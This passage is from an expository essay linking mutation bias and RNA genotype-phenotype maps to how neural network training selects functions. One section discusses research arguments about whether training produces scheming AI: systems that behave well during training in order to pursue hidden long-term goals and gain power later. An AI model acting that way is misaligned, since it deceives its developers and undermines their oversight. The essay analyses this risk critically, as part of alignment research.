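The cause was six letters near that position, where the two strains differ. The differences are silent, meaning they do not change the protein. When the researchers gave the first strain the six letters of the second, the share of populations with the repeated mutation fell from over 95% to zero. The reverse exchange raised it from zero to 80% in the second strain. It is less certain how silent letters affect the rate of a nearby mutation, but one known way is that a single strand of DNA can fold back on itself and expose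 some positions to errors.

This result supports the frequency account, because changing how often a mutation arose changed the outcome. It also fits Wagner's argument that neutral mutations matter for what evolves later, though not in the way he described. The six silent changes left the same swimming mutant one mutation away, but made that mutation far less likely.

Whether a hotspot is an advantage depends on the environment. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, a follow-up to the experiment, reports that quick access to one mutation can speed up adaptation, but a strain with a wider range of mutations may acquire a fitter one.

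A hotspot is an extreme case, so it remains to ask whether ordinary differences in mutation rates also influence adaptation. Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, collected amino acid changes that had evolved independently more than once, in nature or in the laboratory, and were probably adaptive. Transitions were much more common among them than one would expect if mutation rates had no effect. Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (2022), in *Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, went further and estimated how strong the influence is. Their model predicts the number of adaptive changes from a codon c, a group of three DNA letters that specifies an amino acid, to a different amino acid a:

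expected number ∝ f(c) × μ(c, a)^β

Here f(c) is how often codon c occurs in the organism's genes, and μ(c, a) is the total rate of the mutations that turn c into a codon for a. If β is 0, mutation rates have no influence, while if β is 1, a change that arises twice as often contributes to adaptation twice as often. The data for yeast and *E. coli* came from laboratory evolution, and those for the tuberculosis bacterium came from antibiotic-resistant infections in patients.

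| Species | Adaptive changes | Range of mutation rates | β (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 713 | 5.6-fold | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 4.7-fold | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) |
| *M. tuberculosis* | 4,413 | 14.7-fold | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) |

All three estimates are close to 1 and clearly above 0. The laboratory data probably include some non-beneficial mutations that spread because they were in the same genome as a beneficial one. These mutations would reflect mutation rates alone and push β towards 1. The tuberculosis data contain few or no such mutations, since other experiments had confirmed that the changes cause resistance. The tuberculosis estimate is the lowest and least certain of the three.

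Even when β is 1, selection restricts adaptation to the few mutations that help against a drug, and mutation rates then influence which of these evolve most often. The 4,413 changes in tuberculosis include only 283 distinct ones, and a single change that protects against the drug isoniazid accounts for 445 of the total.

When beneficial mutations all have large advantages, their mutation rates can influence which one takes over more than selection does. In their 2023 review, Cano and colleagues describe an experiment by MacLean and co-workers on resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin in another *Pseudomonas* species. The measured rates of the resistance mutations varied 30-fold. The mutations were so beneficial that each had a 45% to 83% chance of surviving its first generations and taking over. Selection could therefore favour one mutation over another by a factor of only about two, and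 the observed frequencies followed the mutation rates, as the theory predicts.

Frequent beneficial mutations can also run out, because a population that has adapted to its environment for a long time has probably already acquired many of them, leaving mostly the rarer kinds. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, tested a prediction based on this argument. In ordinary *E. coli*, about 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions, compared with 33% if all changes were equally likely. The researchers made strains in which the mix ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions, and found that changing the mix changes how many mutations are harmful or beneficial. For the frequency account, this implies that frequent mutations have an advantage mainly after a change of environment, before the population has acquired most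 of the beneficial ones.

### Svensson's objection

The evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson disputed the importance of such biases in a 2022 commentary. In their reply, Cano and colleagues quote him as saying that mutation bias can affect adaptation only under special conditions, including small populations, weak selection and high mutation rates. He also saw no convincing evidence that mutation rates alone strongly influence adaptation, and wrote that "mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection."

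Cano and colleagues answer that the models of arrival bias need none of these conditions. They also reject the image of one force overpowering another, because selection cannot favor a fitter variant that does not yet exist. Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "mutation bias". Svensson defines it as a difference in mutation rates between places in the genome, while his critics use the term for systematic differences between kinds of mutation, such as transitions and transversions.

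The evidence favours the critics. Besides the hotspot, they point to an experiment by Couce and co-workers, who exposed three strains of *E. coli* with different mutation biases to rising doses of an antibiotic. The strains evolved resistance through different mutations, and the differences matched their biases. In repeated laboratory adaptation of four kinds of virus, the most common change was never the most beneficial. In leukaemia, two mutations at the same site give resistance to the drug imatinib. The one that arises more often by mutation is more common among treated patients, although the other gives more resistance.

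Svensson also says that the models assume little existing variation and little competition between mutants, and this condition deserves more weight than the others he lists. Cano and colleagues reply that new mutations need not be so rare that they spread one at a time, because the effect appears in models well outside that limit. But in their own simulations, the effect also fades as the supply of mutations grows. The disagreement is about how often adaptation in nature has to wait for new mutations. It evidently does in some cases, such as resistant tuberculosis. Svensson's doubts are more reasonable for large populations that already contain many useful variants, at least for biases of a few fold. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to find out how important the effect is in general.

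### RNA shapes in living cells

Mutation rates in these studies differ by a factor of 5 to 30, apart from the hotspot. The bolder claim of the frequency account concerns maps in which phenotype frequencies differ by many orders of magnitude, and RNA is the best place to look for its effects in nature. Many RNA molecules have a function of their own instead of carrying instructions for a protein. Researchers took sequences of such molecules, from 40 to 126 letters long, from the fRNAdb database, folded them on a computer, and compared their shapes with those of random sequences of the same length. They recorded only the overall arrangement of stems and loops, ignoring small differences in pairing, so that the same shape would occur often enough to count. At a length of 55 letters, the natural molecules had only 28 shapes, a tiny fraction of those possible, and all 28 were among the most common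 shapes of random sequences. At each length studied, a sample of 1,000 to 100,000 random sequences contained every shape found in nature. The shapes occurred in nature in roughly the same proportions as in random sequences. Cano and colleagues count this as an effect of findability, meaning that evolution favours phenotypes with many genotypes because they are easier to find.

The rival explanation is that selection favours the shapes that many sequences fold into, for instance because they are more robust to mutation. If so, natural molecules should be more robust than random sequences, which have not undergone selection. But an earlier comparison found that robustness varies among natural RNAs in much the same way as among random sequences. This makes a strong preference for robust shapes unlikely and counts against survival of the flattest as the main cause.

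Common shapes might also be more useful, which is harder to rule out because nobody knows how well the unused shapes would work. But random sequences, which contain no information about usefulness, still predict how common the natural shapes are. Selection could produce the same pattern only if the usefulness of shapes rose with their frequency among random sequences in just the right proportion at every sequence length. A simpler explanation is that evolution took the first shape that was good enough and then improved the sequence while keeping that shape. The comparison ignores the finer details of each molecule, so it would not detect that kind of selection.

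The match could also be partly an artefact. The same program folded both sets of sequences, so any error that makes it predict certain shapes too often would affect both. For molecules of 100 letters, the researchers repeated the comparison using natural structures that biologists had worked out by aligning related sequences, and the pattern was similar. Two shapes were clearly more common in the database than among random sequences. One is the cloverleaf of transfer RNA, and the other belongs to a part of the ribosome, the structure in which cells build proteins. Selection may have favoured these shapes, or they may be overrepresented in the database because biologists have studied them so much.

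The robustness account is compatible with all this, but unlike the frequency account, it doesn't explain why one shape should be ten times as common as another when both have enormous networks. Researchers could test usefulness directly by building molecules with some of the rare shapes that evolution has not used and seeing whether they can do the same jobs.

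## What carries over from genomes to network weights

A folding program assigns a shape to every strand of RNA. Similarly, a neural network's parameter-function map assigns a function to every setting of the weights. Ideas about genotype-phenotype maps carry over fairly well to this map, but less well to training, which moves through the map very differently from how an evolving population does.

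### Matching the terms

Training tries to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on the training examples, so low loss corresponds to high fitness. The other main terms match as follows:

| Evolution | Neural network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Setting of all the weights | Weights vary continuously |
| Phenotype | Function the network computes | The loss depends only on its outputs for the training examples |
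| Phenotype frequency | Function volume | Volume depends on how one draws the weights |
| Neutral network | Connected region of equal loss | One region can contain many functions |
| Selection for robustness | Drift toward flat regions | Drift requires noise in training |
| Mutation | Training step | The step follows the slope of the loss |

Function volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function. Researchers don't have to choose how to count RNA strands, because there are finitely many and each counts once. Weights can take any value, so function volume depends on the distribution they are drawn from. Researchers usually use the distribution from which they draw a network's initial weights, but other distributions give other volumes. For example, in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) weakened networks' bias toward simple functions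 by drawing the weights from a wider distribution. Researchers also need a rule for when two functions count as the same, and a common one is that they classify a fixed list of inputs identically.

### Paths of equal loss

In 2018, two groups of researchers, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, looked for paths between the weights of separately trained networks. The loss usually rises to a high barrier along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's, but both groups found curved paths along which it stayed low. Garipov's group needed only a single bend. This property is called mode connectivity. Later work traced part of the straight-line barrier to the fact that two networks can compute nearly the same function with their units in a different order. Reordering one network's units to match the other's can remove much of the barrier.

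Mode connectivity resembles the connected neutral networks of the robustness account. But a neutral RNA mutation preserves the molecule's shape, while a path of equal loss preserves only the size of the errors on the training examples, so the network's outputs on new inputs can change along the way. Such a path is closer to a series of different phenotypes with the same fitness. It also resembles the drifting ribozymes of Hayden and colleagues, whose mutations had no significant effect on the old reaction but affected the new one.

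A path's existence doesn't mean that training will follow it. Garipov's and Draxler's groups found their paths by searching for them between networks that were already trained. Where the loss has reached its minimum, the slope is zero in every direction and plain gradient training stops. The network can then move along the region only through noise, such as that from computing each step on a small random batch of examples, or through some extra pressure, such as a penalty on large weights.

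### Slopes instead of mutations

Mutations arise without regard to whether they help. If training changed weights the same way, then in a network with a million weights, typically only about a thousandth of a step's length would lie along the direction in which the loss falls fastest. A gradient step goes entirely in that direction, so training can reach a function quickly even if hardly any random steps lead toward it. The formula for discovery time therefore has no direct counterpart in training.

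However, the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current weights. It can't guide training to a better function that lies beyond a barrier, or one where the first steps toward it bring no improvement. A single mutation can replace one RNA shape with a very different one, whereas a small gradient step usually changes the network's outputs only slightly.

Evolving populations can climb slopes too, although each mutation is blind. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, starts from the Lande equation, a standard result about traits such as body size:

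change in average traits = C × slope of log fitness

C is a table that records how much each trait varies in the population and which traits vary together. Vanchurin reads the equation as a form of gradient training in which the population's variation sets the size and direction of the steps. In this scheme the genotype corresponds to the weights, as above, but the phenotype corresponds to the activity of the network's units. If no individual differs from the others in some direction, C is zero in that direction and the population cannot move that way, however steep the slope. This is the problem of first appearance, and it limits the resemblance because gradient training largely avoids it. A computer can calculate the slope without first having a network with better weights.

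Training also follows one network rather than a population, so nothing corresponds to fixation. Parts of the network compete instead, because training adjusts all the weights to reduce the same errors. Once one part has removed most of those errors, little remains to drive changes in the rest. A solution that grows quickly can therefore keep a slower one from developing, much as a frequent phenotype can take over a population before a rarer one appears.

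Finally, training depends on its initial weights, just as evolution depends on a population's starting point. In evolution, this is why local frequency predicts discovery better than global frequency does. But a population spreads out from its starting point by mutation, while gradient training without noise always leads from the same initial weights to the same final ones.

### A model with three weights

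A very small model shows how much the starting point can matter. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, and three weights:

output = a × x1 + b × c × x2

In training, the two inputs are always equal, and the correct output is their common value. Any weights with a + bc = 1 therefore fit the training data perfectly, but they can compute different functions. On a new case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is a, which could be any number.

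Gradient flow is gradient training with infinitely small steps. If e = 1 − a − bc is the remaining error, the weights change at these rates (up to a common factor):

da/dt = e

db/dt = e × c

dc/dt = e × b

If b and c start out equal to some value b₀, they stay equal, and b grows by a factor of exp(a) while a rises from zero. Training therefore ends where

a + b₀² × exp(2a) = 1

Starting from a = 0 and b = c = 0.1 gives a = 0.94, so the model relies almost entirely on x1. Starting from b = c = 0.5 instead gives a = 0.42, so the model relies more on x2. The product bc grows b² + c² times as fast as a, which at the start is 2% as fast in the first case and 50% in the second. If b and c both start at exactly zero, they stay there.

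The alternative is to ignore training and ask which solutions take up the most volume. Suppose someone draws a, b and c from standard normal distributions and keeps only the draws that fit almost perfectly. The probability density of a among these draws is proportional to

exp(−a²/2) × K₀(|1 − a|)

where K₀ is a Bessel function, a standard mathematical function that becomes very large near zero. It appears because many pairs of b and c have a product near zero, since only one of the two has to be small. Numerical integration shows that about 31% of the draws have a below 0.5 and so rely mainly on x2. About 24% have a between 0.9 and 1.1.

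These volumes are the same for both training runs, so they cannot explain why one run ends at 0.94 and the other at 0.42. But this comparison somewhat understates how well volume predicts training, because it sets two hand-picked starting points against a random sample. When gradient flow starts from standard normal weights, about 45% of runs end with a below 0.5, compared with 31% for sampling. The training figure is higher because b² + c² averages 2 at the start, so bc typically changes faster than a. For random starting weights of this size, volume gives a rough idea of where training ends. With much smaller initial weights, nearly every run would end close to a = 1, and volume under the standard normal distribution would be a poor guide.

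The model also has a counterpart to neutral networks. The perfect solutions form one connected surface, because a = 1 − bc gives a solution for every choice of b and c. But the weights for a single function, with a and bc both fixed, form two separate curves unless bc is zero. The weights can't move continuously from b = c = 0.5 to b = c = −0.5 without changing the function, because b and c would have to pass through zero, which would change bc. Neutral sets in RNA split in a similar way, for instance between strands with a G–C pair and strands with a C–G pair.

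Some points on the surface are flatter than others. Small random changes of typical size s to each weight raise the loss by about s² × (1 + b² + c²)/2, so the flattest and most robust solution has a = 1 and b = c = 0. If noise makes training drift toward flat regions, the model will gradually rely less on x2 and more on x1 while fitting the training examples equally well.

### Noise, entropy and selection without mutation

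Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, calculate where noise leads in the long run. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with constant random jolts of equal strength in all directions, and add a penalty on large weights. After a long enough time, the probability that the network computes function f is

P(f) ∝ exp(−loss(f)/T) × Z(f)

The temperature T measures the strength of the noise. Z(f) is the total volume of the weights that compute f, with large weights counting for less. The logarithm of this expression is a term for low loss plus a term for volume, so it has the same form as Iwasa's free fitness.

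If the noise is very weak and the penalty then becomes very weak too, the network ends up with the smallest weights that fit the data. In the three-weight model, these are a = 1 and b = c = 0. Portilheiro and colleagues focus more on the case where the noise stays constant and only the penalty fades. The result then depends on the architecture. For a model whose output is a product of two weights times the input, the volume term favours no function over another. For a product of two square matrices, it favours matrices that shrink some directions of the input almost to zero, which is a kind of simplicity.

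The most extreme result concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. As the penalty approaches zero, the probability that the whole network outputs zero for every input approaches 1, even if this function fits the data badly. Portilheiro and colleagues call this "heat death". Many weight settings produce this function, and their volume grows so much faster than that of the useful solutions that it eventually outweighs any difference in loss. In 512 simulated runs of a network with three hidden layers and no penalty, more and more networks came to output zero for every input, while the average loss rose. Similarly, in survival of the flattest, a robust but less fit type displaces a fitter one.

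Like free fitness, these results describe a balance that takes time to establish. For the simplest models, Portilheiro and colleagues prove that training without any penalty approaches the predicted distribution. However, their bound on the remaining difference shrinks only as the inverse square root of the logarithm of training time, so halving it can require raising the training time to the fourth power. Noise in ordinary training also differs between directions, and Portilheiro and colleagues note that it can draw weights toward particular regions among those that compute the same function. These results therefore show that volume can cause heat death in principle, but they don't predict it in practical networks.

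Volume can also produce simplicity through selection alone. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, use the fact that selection among existing types follows the same equation as Bayesian learning:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × fitness

new belief ∝ old belief × probability of the evidence

In the simulations, each member of a population is a rule that turns signals from the environment into a phenotype, and some rules have more adjustable parameters than others. The population starts with 2,000 rules at each level of complexity, and there are no mutations. The fittest rule in any given generation is usually in the most complex group, but it is a different rule each time because these rules fit the noise. Simpler groups lead for a while, but the group that eventually wins tends to have the same complexity as the environment. This is implicit regularization, meaning the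 process avoids needless complexity without an explicit penalty for it.

In this model every rule is present from the start, so none has to arrive. The model therefore describes the result of drawing many weight settings at random and favouring those that fit. It describes gradient training only if training behaves like such a draw.

### Counting possible goals

In AI safety, some arguments about the goals that advanced AI systems will learn depend on the same issue. Systems with different goals can behave identically in training, just as models with a = 0.94 and a = 0.42 give the same outputs when the inputs agree. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether a system might perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, which he calls scheming. One of the main arguments for expecting this is a counting argument:

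1. A system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to perform well. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, it has to value gold coins, the reward itself, or something closely tied to them.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, provided that good behaviour in training helps it reach that goal later.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that perform well, so training will probably produce a schemer.

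The argument's premises compare numbers of goals, and its conclusion follows only if training produces each kind of goal roughly in proportion to how many there are. The argument is about volume, and it leaves open whether training can get from its starting point to a schemer.

Carlsmith does not accept this strict version. He writes that if Bob prefers Mexican food, it hardly matters that his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Training might similarly favour non-schemers as a class, for instance because schemers spend effort on extra reasoning. Even if schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to one, a hundred training steps that each halved the possibilities could make up for it. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer make scheming worth taking seriously without fixing its probability. He put the overall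 chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed system that is somewhat above human level and understands its own situation.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody. Far more functions fit a set of training examples without generalizing than fit them and generalize, so by the same reasoning neural networks should never generalize. In one example, researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. More than 10^430,000,000 functions give the right answers to those problems, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers to most other problems, yet the network learned to solve new ones.

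The parody counts every function once, but as a comment under the essay points out, more weight settings produce each of the simpler functions. Similarly, counting RNA strands instead of shapes gives more weight to the common shapes. Belrose and Pope thus have a good case against counting functions, or goals, as if they were equally likely. They do not refute an argument that weights each goal by its function volume, but anyone making that argument has to show that schemers have more volume, which a list of possible goals cannot do.

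Some of the replies try to fill this gap with simplicity. One argues that a program that leaves its goal to chance is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, so the large number of arbitrary goals and the simplicity of not specifying a goal amount to the same thing. Another commenter objects that if some goals are much more probable than others, we can't judge how likely they are by counting them. This commenter cites a game-playing system that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes was enough to make the system go for the coin, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. The example suggests that training favours simple solutions, but it can't show whether scheming is one of them, because the system was not capable of scheming.

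Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals are the right thing to count. On their view, an AI system learns many separate habits, and a goal is only people's summary of them. If so, no part of the network stores a goal that training selects from many possible ones. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues also have evidence that bears more closely on reachability. They deliberately trained networks to fit the training examples but fail on new ones. These networks fitted almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were close to those of an ordinary trained network that scored 98.5%, so training evidently doesn't find a solution just because it is nearby. The bad solutions may occupy very little volume, or the slopes may lead away from them, but we can't tell which from the distances alone.

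In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that evolution could never find working proteins because they are such a tiny fraction of all sequences. The comparison is fair where an argument relies on numbers alone. Maynard Smith suggested that working proteins form a connected network, and counting sequences can't show whether they do, because that depends on which proteins can be reached from which others.

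### High and low path dependence

Hubinger (2022) separates the two kinds of argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* by considering two possible worlds. With low path dependence, similar training runs converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happens early on. With high path dependence, they can reach very different solutions, depending on which changes come first and how much each one improves performance.

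The counting argument applies when path dependence is low. Hubinger compares AI systems to people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants the same things as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it requires, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. There is only one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, but there are many more Pascals because a Pascal can care about anything. A Pascal's goal can also be simpler, because it doesn't have to match what the developers want. Both premises are about volume. Hubinger counts it against a Pascal that he needs more computation, since he must first work out that obedience serves his purposes.

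Hubinger argues that when path dependence is high, the result of training depends on which goals are easy to reach. A system probably learns a great deal about the world, including how its own training works, before its goals match what the developers intended. Perfecting those goals would take many small corrections. Hubinger considers it a short and easy path for training to turn an imperfect goal, such as getting gold coins now, into a long-term one. This change improves performance at once because it gives the system a reason to do exactly what its training rewards.

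Carlsmith questions whether gradient training could find a schemer-like goal. Each tiny change to the weights would have to improve performance, and a system that cares about gold coins over a slightly longer period may not perform any better until the period is long enough to make scheming worthwhile. There may be no gradient to follow, much as there is none for b and c in the three-weight model when both are zero. Carlsmith does not rule the path out, and he notes that if schemer-like goals are very common, one of them is more likely to be close to wherever training happens to be. Similarly, local frequency in RNA tends to follow global frequency.

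The evidence for the two worlds is hard to interpret. For high path dependence, Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that had the same further training but generalized very differently. For low path dependence, he cites networks that settle on an exact algorithm after a long period of apparently random behaviour, and Mingard and co-workers' finding that trained networks resemble randomly drawn ones that fit the data. Carlsmith points out that differences between runs are compatible with random drawing. In the three-weight model, randomly drawn solutions vary widely even though no training path is involved. Conversely, runs that all start with very small weights agree closely with one another, even though the starting point determines the result. To separate reachability from volume, researchers have to compare the solutions that training finds with those that random drawing finds,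 not just one training run with another.

Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence. Carlsmith's guess is that the path matters, and he thinks scheming is more likely if it does.

Hubinger and Carlsmith also disagree about whether a system's long-term goal changes once it has begun to scheme. Its performance no longer depends on which long-term goal it has, so all such goals form something like a neutral set. Hubinger expects the goal to stay the same, because training no longer pushes it to change, apart from any penalty on the weights. Carlsmith considers it possible that the goal would "float around" within the set. The system's final goal depends on the path training took if the goal stays fixed, but on the volume of weight space each goal occupies if it drifts for long enough. Drift would also weaken the case for scheming, because a system has less to gain from protecting a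 goal that will change anyway.

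## Randomly drawn weights compared with trained ones

Suppose someone draws a network's weights at random many times and keeps only the networks that get every training example right. The frequency account holds that function volume decides the outcome of training, so it predicts that gradient training will end on each function about as often as this procedure does. The volume hypothesis is a weaker claim, which holds if most of these networks also do well on new examples, whichever functions they compute.

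### Why simple functions have more volume

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis brought the idea of phenotype bias to neural networks in a 2019 paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They found that function volumes differ by many orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as functions become more complex:

P(f) ≲ 2^(b − a × K(f))

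Here P(f) is the volume of function f, K(f) is the length of its shortest description in bits, and a and b are constants that depend on the map. Nobody can calculate K(f) exactly, so researchers estimate it, for instance from how well the list of a function's outputs compresses. The rule sets only an upper limit on volume, so a complex function cannot have a large volume, but a simple one may also have a small volume.

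One cause of this bias is redundancy. A simple function places few constraints on the weights, so many of them can vary without changing it, like the free positions in the artificial sequence map.

Another way to see the bias is to look at two inputs at a time. In a network with very wide layers and random weights, the outputs for any list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. If the outputs for two inputs have correlation ρ, the network puts both inputs in the same one of two classes with probability

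1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The probability that a network with randomly drawn weights gives two images the same label is 50% if its outputs for them are uncorrelated, 86% if their correlation is 0.9, and 95% if it is 0.99. Similar images usually have strongly correlated outputs, so functions that give similar images the same label occupy far more volume in weight space than functions that label them haphazardly.

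Most of the bias disappears if the correlations do. In 2025, Mingard, Louis and two co-workers studied this with Boolean functions, which return yes or no for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, there are 128 combinations and 2^128 functions. The researchers pushed their networks into a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are almost unrelated. This weakened the bias toward simple functions and made the networks generalize worse.

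A weaker bias does so much harm because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. About 2^k functions have a shortest description of k bits. If each has a volume of about 2^−k, all levels of complexity have roughly the same total volume. If volume falls more slowly than that as k grows, complex functions take up nearly all the space.

A bias toward simple functions helps only if the function to be learned is simple. Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. They report that ReLU is close to the best choice for classifying images. On 16 datasets of tabular data, though, standard ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. Activation functions fitted to each dataset closed the gap by letting networks learn more complex functions. Most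 comparisons of random and trained networks use image classification, so they test the volume hypothesis where it is most likely to hold.

### Matching individual functions

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two procedures function by function. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard form of gradient training, computes each step on a small random batch of examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until it correctly classified every digit as odd or even. Then they recorded its answers for 100 other images. They did this a million times from different random weights, and counted two networks as computing the same function if all 100 answers agreed.

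There are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible lists of answers, and a network this large can produce any of them while fitting the training images perfectly. Nobody could find such networks by drawing weights at random, because a random network is far too unlikely to get all 10,000 training images right. Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process instead. They fixed its outputs on the training images to the correct labels, calculated the resulting distribution of outputs on the test images, and drew a million samples from it.

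Training and random drawing mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random draws. A few tens of these functions accounted for 90% of the results in each sample, and their probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That difference is small because the volumes of functions that fit the training data can vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The average error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random drawing.

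Good functions are too rare for their number to explain the low error of the random draws. More than half of the possible lists contain between 47 and 53 mistakes, and only about one in 10^25 contains three or fewer. The few good functions must have enormously more volume than the typical bad one to dominate the draws.

Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement on pictures of clothing for convolutional networks, which are designed to suit images, and on film reviews for a network that reads them word by word. The agreement also held for several variants of SGD. With the usual loss function for classification, the Gaussian process has no exact solution, so they needed a second approximation called expectation propagation. The match was looser there, possibly because of errors in the approximation.

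An idealized form of gradient descent, which assumes infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps, produced functions that covered only 65.8% of what SGD found. Randomly drawing weights, which ignores gradients, predicted the results of SGD better than this idealized training did.

Training settings still affected the error rate. Networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, had an error rate of 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size for the larger batches reduced their error rate to 2.14%. Function volume cannot explain these differences because it does not depend on batch size or step size. Mingard and colleagues argue that volume explains why networks generalize at all, while such details of training affect how well they generalize. That seems fair for errors of one or two percent.

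The results of random drawing and training no longer matched when 20% of the training images had random labels. Functions found by both procedures still made up 99.3% of the random draws, but only 24.3% of the trained networks. Training found nearly all the high-volume functions and many low-volume ones. Its average error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random drawing.

Mingard and colleagues explain this by the strength of the bias. A function's volume is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it, whereas the probability that training ends on it depends on its basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. These probabilities can differ, but if one function has a trillion times the volume of another, its basin is probably larger too, whatever else affects training. With random labels, many functions have more similar volumes, so other influences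 can affect which one training finds. With clean labels, as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, the bias toward functions with few errors strengthened and the match became tighter.

The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on a Gaussian process instead of actual random networks. The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide layers. It approximates untrained networks of 1,024 units well, but may not match them as well after conditioning on thousands of labels. Wenzel and co-workers approximated random drawing for networks of finite width in a different way and found larger differences from SGD. The Gaussian process method also works only for small test sets, because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of samples needed.

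### Guessing weights until they fit

Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew the weights of real networks at random in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), the paper that named the volume hypothesis. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and started again whenever a network misclassified a training image, a procedure they call Guess & Check. They used only 2 to 32 images from two classes, because if each answer were a coin toss, a network would classify all 32 correctly about once in 4.3 billion tries.

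Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, an early image network, with over 10,000 weights. It can fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images, yet the networks with randomly drawn weights generalized about as well as trained ones. They concluded that volume alone lets networks generalize when there is little data.

But they compared only networks with similar loss, after rescaling the weights. In slides for a talk about the work, they acknowledge that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. They also tried gradient-free search methods on larger training sets and again found similar accuracy. They note that this result does not directly support the volume hypothesis. Such a search starts at a particular point and moves in small steps, so reachability could affect its outcome as much as volume does.

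In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced the agreement between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original study, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%.

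Large weights produce large outputs. Once a network with large outputs classifies every training image correctly, its loss and the slope of the loss are close to zero, so training practically stops. With smaller weights, training continues and moves the boundary between the classes further from the training images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect the guessed networks because, in a ReLU network of this kind, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number scales the outputs without changing the predicted class.

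When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly drawn networks that already fitted the training data, test accuracy improved in almost every case. Training could therefore reach better solutions that random drawing seldom found. For very small training sets, this is strong evidence against the volume hypothesis. It also weakens the frequency account for these sets, since volume does not predict what properly trained networks compute.

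Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Widening the layers made trained networks more accurate but barely changed the accuracy of guessed ones, or the probability that a guessed network fitted the training images. Adding layers usually made guessed networks less accurate, and trained ones less accurate or no better. The advantage of width thus seems to come from training, while the harm from depth is already present in the parameter-function map. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks often do well with more data.

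### Measuring entropy instead

Guessing weights at random becomes infeasible with more data, so Entao Yang and co-workers used a method from physics. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the loss as energy. The entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of all weights with a given training loss and a given accuracy on new examples. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already used this approach on a small network that separates two spirals of points, and found that the solutions with the most volume were very accurate.

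Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025; journal version 2026), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended the comparison to house prices, images and the properties of polymers. At each level of training loss, they compared the typical random solution with the average of many SGD runs. The random solutions were usually more accurate on new examples, but the advantage was slight or absent on the polymer task, where they adapted a language model trained on chemical formulas.

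These results look like the opposite of Peleg and Hein's, but the networks were very different. The network for handwritten digits had only 362 weights and was trained on 250 images. When Yang and colleagues widened another network from 30 to 1,000 units per layer, the advantage of random solutions shrank and finally vanished. Peleg and Hein also found that wider layers improve SGD's results relative to random drawing. Most practical networks are much wider than the ones for which random solutions clearly did better.

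### A count over binary networks

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, and measured what happens at amounts in between. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so that volume becomes a count of weight settings, like a count of RNA strands. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings. The task was to sort images into ten classes. A network that guessed at random would classify 600 images correctly with a probability of 10^−600.

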